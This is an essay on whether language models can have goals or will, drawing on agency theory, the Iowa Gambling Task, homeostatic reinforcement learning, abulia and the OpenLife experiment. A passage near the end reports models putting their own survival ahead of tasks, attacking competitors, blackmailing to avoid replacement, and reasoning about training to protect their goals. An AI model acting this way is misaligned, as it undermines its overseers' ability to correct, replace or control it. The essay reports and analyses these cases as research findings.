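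In 2025, Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson compared language models with about 29,000 human players of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than people did. They mainly tried the elements they had used least, whereas people also favored elements that seemed likely to lead to many further combinations. The exception was OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, which outperformed people. Since o1 had no body or new senses, the improvement more likely came from longer reasoning or the training behind it.

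All these studies used models that are now at least a year and a half old. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that language models can discover rules through their own tests, since the newest ones do so with fewer actions than most people. But the human testers for ARC-AGI-3 were members of the public with jobs, and nobody has published a comparison of children with models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on either kind of task. These models could still have the adult bias and do well, because a game designed to make its rules discoverable may never require a player to take an unusual rule seriously on little evidence.

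### Achieving more or thinking alike

Tools and feedback have clearly helped models achieve more, but there is much less evidence that they have made models think more like people. A model playing one of the games forms a guess, tests it and revises it, much as a person does. Any efficient learner would probably have to do something similar, so this is weak evidence of humanlike thinking. Models also do things a typical person doesn't, such as writing a small library of programs for a single maze or finishing in half the usual number of moves.

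The adult bias about blickets is a closer resemblance because people and models make the same mistake, which models probably learned from text. Training on checkable outcomes does nothing to preserve such mistakes. A program that passes its tests earns the same reward whether or not a person would have written it that way, and a bias that leads to failed tests becomes less likely. Training a model to imitate people's writing can therefore make it more humanlike, while training it on results can make it less humanlike even if its answers improve.

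When DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only from its own games, it also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. That network remained better at this, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

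## Needs, drives and will

When a language model repairs a program or works out the rules of a game, somebody else has given it the goal. Many critics accept that models pursue such goals well. But they argue that human goals come from the need to stay alive, so a system with nothing at stake can't have goals of its own.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that living things have a goal of their own, which is to go on existing. A stone lasts without doing anything, but a bacterium survives only as long as it takes in food and repairs its outer membrane, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whether or not anyone is there to judge. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, quote Jonas's remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) connects self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

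Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are better or worse for the system itself.
2. Outcomes are better or worse for a system only if it has to act to keep itself going.
3. A language model does not have to act to keep itself going.
4. Therefore, a language model has no goals of its own.

The third premise is true of ordinary models. A model's weights are a file that stays on a disk without having to maintain itself, and a bad answer doesn't damage it. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The conclusion also isn't yet about thinking. A critic who claims that models can't reason as people do has to add that reasoning requires goals of one's own.

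### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of an agent and found a shared idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this idea into three conditions, all of which a system must meet to count as an agent.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. A cell does this by building a membrane, but a gas in a bottle doesn't, because the bottle holds it together. Robots usually don't either, since people decide which parts count as the robot.

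*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. A diver and a person who falls off the same cliff move through the air in much the same way, but the diver caused the fall. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

*Normativity* means that the system acts according to norms that come from itself, so it can fail by its own standards. A tremor in Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own body but isn't an action, because it serves none of their goals.

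A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency, but not that it is necessary. Other networks of processes that sustain one another, such as a person's habits, might also qualify, so their account doesn't rule out machines in advance.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it fails them. The table adapts that analysis and extends it to an agent with tools.

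| | Bacterium | Language model answering a question | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Builds and repairs itself | People build it and keep it running | The same, though it can rewrite its own notes |
| Asymmetry | Swims toward sugar | Starts only when it gets a prompt | Chooses its next step, and a timer can start it |
| Normativity | Sugar keeps it alive | Developers set the standards in training | The user sets the goal, though the agent can detect failure |

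For a language model, it isn't clear whether we should be judging the weights, the chips that run them or the text of one conversation. *Transforming Agency* compares the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) says that an agent built on a language model can decide its next action but can't refuse to produce a response.

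Tools mostly help language models meet the asymmetry criterion. *Transforming Agency* accepts that a model which reads its own output and acts on it is less purely reactive. Its claim that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone asks is out of date. Current models often catch errors in their own reasoning, and a coding assistant changes its approach when a test fails. But the test still serves the user's goal. If the assistant gave up halfway, the program would stay broken and nothing would go wrong for the assistant.

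People depend on farms and hospitals, so needing outside help can't disqualify a machine. The relevant difference is that a person's body turns food into more of itself, while nothing a language model does repairs its chips. But there is no obvious reason this should affect how well it thinks. Claude fails at least two of the conditions, yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis it found with Levent Alpöge in November 2026 passed the Lean community's checks. The conditions concern how a system is organized, and a system can fail them and still reason well. Miller (2025) sets a lower bar in *An Eye for an 'I'*, accepting some AI models as low-level agents already but reserving the higher levels for systems that can sense and change the world with a body.

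### Bodily feeling and decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio offers a reason to think needs do matter to reasoning. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumor and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and could list the options in a difficult situation and predict their results. But he couldn't manage his working day or make sensible choices, and he lost his job, savings and marriage. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment, then calmly accepted the one Damasio suggested.

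Damasio's explanation is that bodily feeling narrows the choice before reasoning begins. When a choice ends badly, the person's heart races or their stomach tightens. When a similar option comes up later, the brain brings back some of that reaction, which marks the option as one to avoid. Damasio called these reactions somatic markers, and he thinks they depend on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Without them, a person has to compare every option by calculation, and everyday decisions have too many options for that.

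Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea in 1994 with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Participants get $2,000 in play money and draw cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins them some money, but some cards also make them lose some. Nobody tells the participants how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
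|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy people tended to try all the decks and then move to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. In a 1997 study, the team also measured sweating. Healthy participants began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and they started choosing the better decks before they could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. The patients showed no such rise in sweating, and some of them chose badly even after they had worked out which decks were worse.

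Later studies weakened nearly every step of this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so their choices could be explained without an unconscious signal. Sweating may reflect the size of the possible wins and losses rather than how bad a deck is. When Ian Tomb and colleagues rearranged the game in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, people sweated more before choosing from those decks.

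The game may also test something other than foresight. In the original version, the first eight cards of deck B win $800 without a loss, so a player has to learn that B is good and then unlearn it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah knew that patients with ventromedial damage have trouble reversing what they have learned. In 2005 they moved the losses to the beginning of the decks, and the patients then did as well as healthy people.

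If signals from the body guide these choices, people whose brains get fewer such signals should choose worse. But patients with spinal cord injuries, and patients whose nerves no longer control heart rate and sweating normally, have played the game about as well as healthy people. Damasio answers that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without waiting for the body. That may be right, but it means a working body isn't needed at the moment of choosing, and it makes the theory harder to test.

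The patients do have trouble in daily life, and some form of learned liking and disliking probably helps people choose. A program that kept a running total for each deck would find the good ones without any bodily response. But the card game is easy to score, and a running total is much less help to someone deciding whether to leave a job.

### Giving a machine something to regulate

Kadambi, Damasio and colleagues divide embodiment into two kinds. External embodiment, which roboticists have concentrated on, covers dealings with the outside world, such as seeing a cup and reaching for it. Internal embodiment is a lasting model of the system's own condition, such as its energy or temperature, that the system uses to keep itself stable. A room can be bright or dark without much harm to a person, but blood sugar has to stay within a narrow range. Kadambi and colleagues therefore treat signals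 from inside the body as a different kind of data, which an organism must control as well as interpret.

They propose giving multimodal models internal variables that change over time and affect what the model is rewarded for. They also propose tests. In one, a model would have to "rest" or look for "food" when its simulated energy ran low, even if that interfered with its assigned task. In another, one model's state would affect another's, and researchers would watch whether either helped the other. When the paper appeared in 2025, nobody had applied internal embodiment in this biological sense to such models.

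Their evidence that models perform worse because they lack internal states is thin. The main example is a picture in which a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People recognize the figure at once, while Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also lacks internal states, recognized the upright figure and failed only when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees, so the problem looks more like one of vision.

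#### Reward as relief

Homeostatic reinforcement learning shows how internal states could produce goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer decides what earns a reward, such as winning a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate the reward from the agent's own condition. Each internal variable has a set point, the value at which the body works best. The drive measures how far the variables are from their set points:

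drive = (sum over all variables of |set point − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. Suppose an agent has two needs, food and water, and that n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square root of hunger⁴ + thirst⁴, where hunger and thirst are the distances from the two set points. A meal raises the agent's energy by 0.1, and we multiply all rewards by 100 to make them easier to read. The same meal then has these values:

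| Agent | Hunger | Thirst | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Slightly hungry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Very hungry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 11 |
| Very hungry and very thirsty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 7 |

The meal is worth almost four times as much to the very hungry agent as to the slightly hungry one. It punishes the agent that has just eaten, because it pushes that agent past its set point. Thirst makes food less valuable, as it does for animals. These differences follow from the agent's needs, so no designer had to specify when food is good.

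These results depend on n and m, which set the shape of the drive. If both were 1, the meal would be worth 10 to both hungry agents. Keramati and Gutkin recommend n > m > 1 because it reproduces known behavior, including the finding that animals work harder for food when they are hungrier. The equation therefore summarizes that behavior but doesn't explain why it exists.

The curve also makes the agent avoid risk. Suppose the very hungry agent can choose between one certain meal and a coin toss for two meals or none. Two meals would reduce the drive from 0.36 to 0.16, a reward of 20, so the coin toss gives an average reward of 10, while the certain meal gives 11. People show a similar preference for a sure thing. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists this risk aversion among several behaviors that follow from the drive without being added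 separately.

The total reward also doesn't reflect how long the agent goes hungry. If the very hungry agent ends the week exactly at its set point, its rewards add up to 36 whether it ate on Monday or starved until Sunday, because each rise in the drive cancels a later fall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set points over time.

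#### What such agents have done

Agents of this kind can prepare for a need before it arises. Experimenters repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up at the cue kept it closer to its set point.

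Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated animal with four legs and eight joints. It needed two nutrients, one from red food and one from blue, and its reward came from its nutrient balance, apart from small penalties for effort and for tilting its body. It learned to control its legs and find food. When the researchers offered food with the wrong mixture, it compromised between too much of one nutrient and too little of the other in ways that biologists have recorded in real animals. The compromise depended on the metabolism they had given it.

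Kadambi and colleagues hope that internal states would make AI systems kinder. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) includes a relevant simulation, in which two agents each had high or low energy and only one had food. At every step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. When it cared only about its own energy, it rarely shared, even if it could observe that its partner was hungry. It shared once the researchers changed its reward by adding half of its partner's drive to its own, but it passed food far more often than necessary if it couldn't also observe its partner's state. This suggests that giving a machine needs doesn't by itself make it considerate.

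All of this happened in small simulated worlds, and none of the agents was a language model. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin also cite work that used the method in real-world systems, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes robots that regulate their energy on similar principles.

People also do many things that homeostasis doesn't obviously explain. A reviewer's comment in eLife, which published Keramati and Gutkin's paper, gives obesity and drug-taking as examples. The theory can explain part of this, because if the brain estimates a food's value from its taste before the body has digested it, very tasty food can mislead the estimate and cause overeating. It is harder to see which set point a person approaches by writing a novel or going on hunger strike.

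A programmer also chooses a homeostatic agent's set points, so a critic can say that its goals are still not its own. But people didn't choose their need for sugar either; evolution gave it to them. On Jonas's view, the difference is that a person without sugar dies. When a simulated animal's energy leaves the permitted range, the program restarts.

### People who answer but start nothing

If reasoning depends on wanting something, people who lose their wants should also lose the ability to reason. Abulia, a lack of will, follows damage to parts of the frontal lobes or to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start actions. Patients with severe forms may sit all day without speaking, moving or complaining of boredom, and some say their minds are empty.

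In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients like this who could still think when someone prompted them. They answered questions sensibly, carried out instructions, and in several cases scored normally on intelligence tests. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move, which he did at once.

In a 2008 experiment by Liane Schmidt, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, patients with this condition squeezed a handle, sometimes for money. They could squeeze harder when told to, but the offer of more money made much less difference to them than to healthy people. Their skin still responded differently to large and small sums. They seemed to register what a reward was worth but could not turn that into effort.

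A chatbot resembles these patients on the surface, since it answers well but does nothing until somebody asks. The patients show that an adult can reason on request with very little will, but they all grew up wanting things, so they don't show that a person could learn to reason without will. Many patients with abulia are also slow or have trouble planning, so the condition isn't always a pure loss of will.

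Removing the prompt shows how much it contributes to a model's behavior. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents built on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google their own memory and online accounts, but no assigned task. The agents started with $600 and could try to earn more online. Every call to the underlying model cost money, and the researchers treated running out as death.

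None of the agents earned enough to keep running, and from May the researchers paid them a basic income of $15 a day. After nearly three months one agent, sami, sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. The agents also composed music, built websites and warned one another about scams. But Masumori and colleagues conclude that models that are good at solving problems they are given are markedly worse at finding problems they could solve to keep themselves running. They also blame the internet, where sign-up forms and phone checks are designed for human users.

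Some of what looked like will came from the instructions. The software that OpenLife builds on originally gave its agents the line "You have no independent goals." In late April the researchers removed this text and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world, and the agents' unprompted messages then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes around the same time and say they can't separate the causes. An agent described as alive may just be acting out that description. The agents' budget was also only information in their text, whereas hunger in homeostatic reinforcement learning changes the reward and therefore what the agent learns.

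### Preferences and goals in models

Language models show something like preferences when researchers ask them to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two possible events, then tested whether a single score for each event could explain the choices. A model fails the test if it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because no set of scores can produce that pattern. The method allows for some randomness. If two events have average scores of 2 and 1, and each score varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the higher-scoring event about 76 percent of the time.

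Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the scores predicted their choices better. Some preferences were ones nobody would have trained on purpose, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries more than others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they grow more capable.

The main objection is that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that models' answers to questions about values vary considerably with small changes in format, including whether the model may stay neutral. A forced choice produces a ranking even if the model has no settled view. People's stated preferences also shift with wording, so instability alone doesn't mean a model has none. But it makes a precise ranking hard to trust, and averaging over many versions of a question can hide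 the shifts.

Consistent preferences would not amount to will either. A chess program, for example, ranks positions very consistently but wants nothing. Behavior over a long task is better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. Masumori and colleagues cite a simulation in which language-model agents short of resources put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. They also cite an Anthropic study in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its behavior during training will shape later models, apparently to protect goals that its developers wanted.

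None of these models needed to stay alive in Jonas's sense, so their behavior must have another source. It may come from the text they were trained on, which is full of characters who fight to survive. It may also follow from having any goal at all, since a coding assistant that someone switches off can't finish the repair. Organisms have goals because they need to stay alive, whereas a model could develop a tendency to protect itself because someone gave it a goal.

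### Will as a condition for reasoning and as part of being human

Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one hard goal among others, and Sutton's definition of intelligence also requires only goals, not goals that protect a life. AlphaGo Zero supports this view, because it learned to play Go better than any person although losing did it no harm. A defender of the survival argument can reply that winning mattered to DeepMind and not to the program. That is true, but the program would have chosen its moves equally well if the goal had been its own.

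Learning to reason does seem to need something that makes some results count as better than others, because otherwise nothing would push the learner to change in one direction rather than another. Human infants have hunger, curiosity and the pleasure of company. Language models are trained with a penalty for prediction errors and then with rewards. Their success at mathematics and programming is good evidence that this pressure doesn't have to come from inside the learner. The evidence is less clear for open-ended work, where choosing the problem is a large part of the task and OpenLife's agents did badly.

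Will matters more directly to whether a system thinks as people do. People spend much of their time thinking about food, money, illness and one another because these things affect them. A system with no needs might solve problems about these things as well as a person, but never think about them unprompted. Needs also affect how people reason, since the same offer looks different to someone who is hungry, frightened or in debt. A language model can reproduce this by describing how a hungry person would choose, and a homeostatic agent chooses because of its own state, but so far no system combines a language model's use of language with a homeostatic agent's changing needs.
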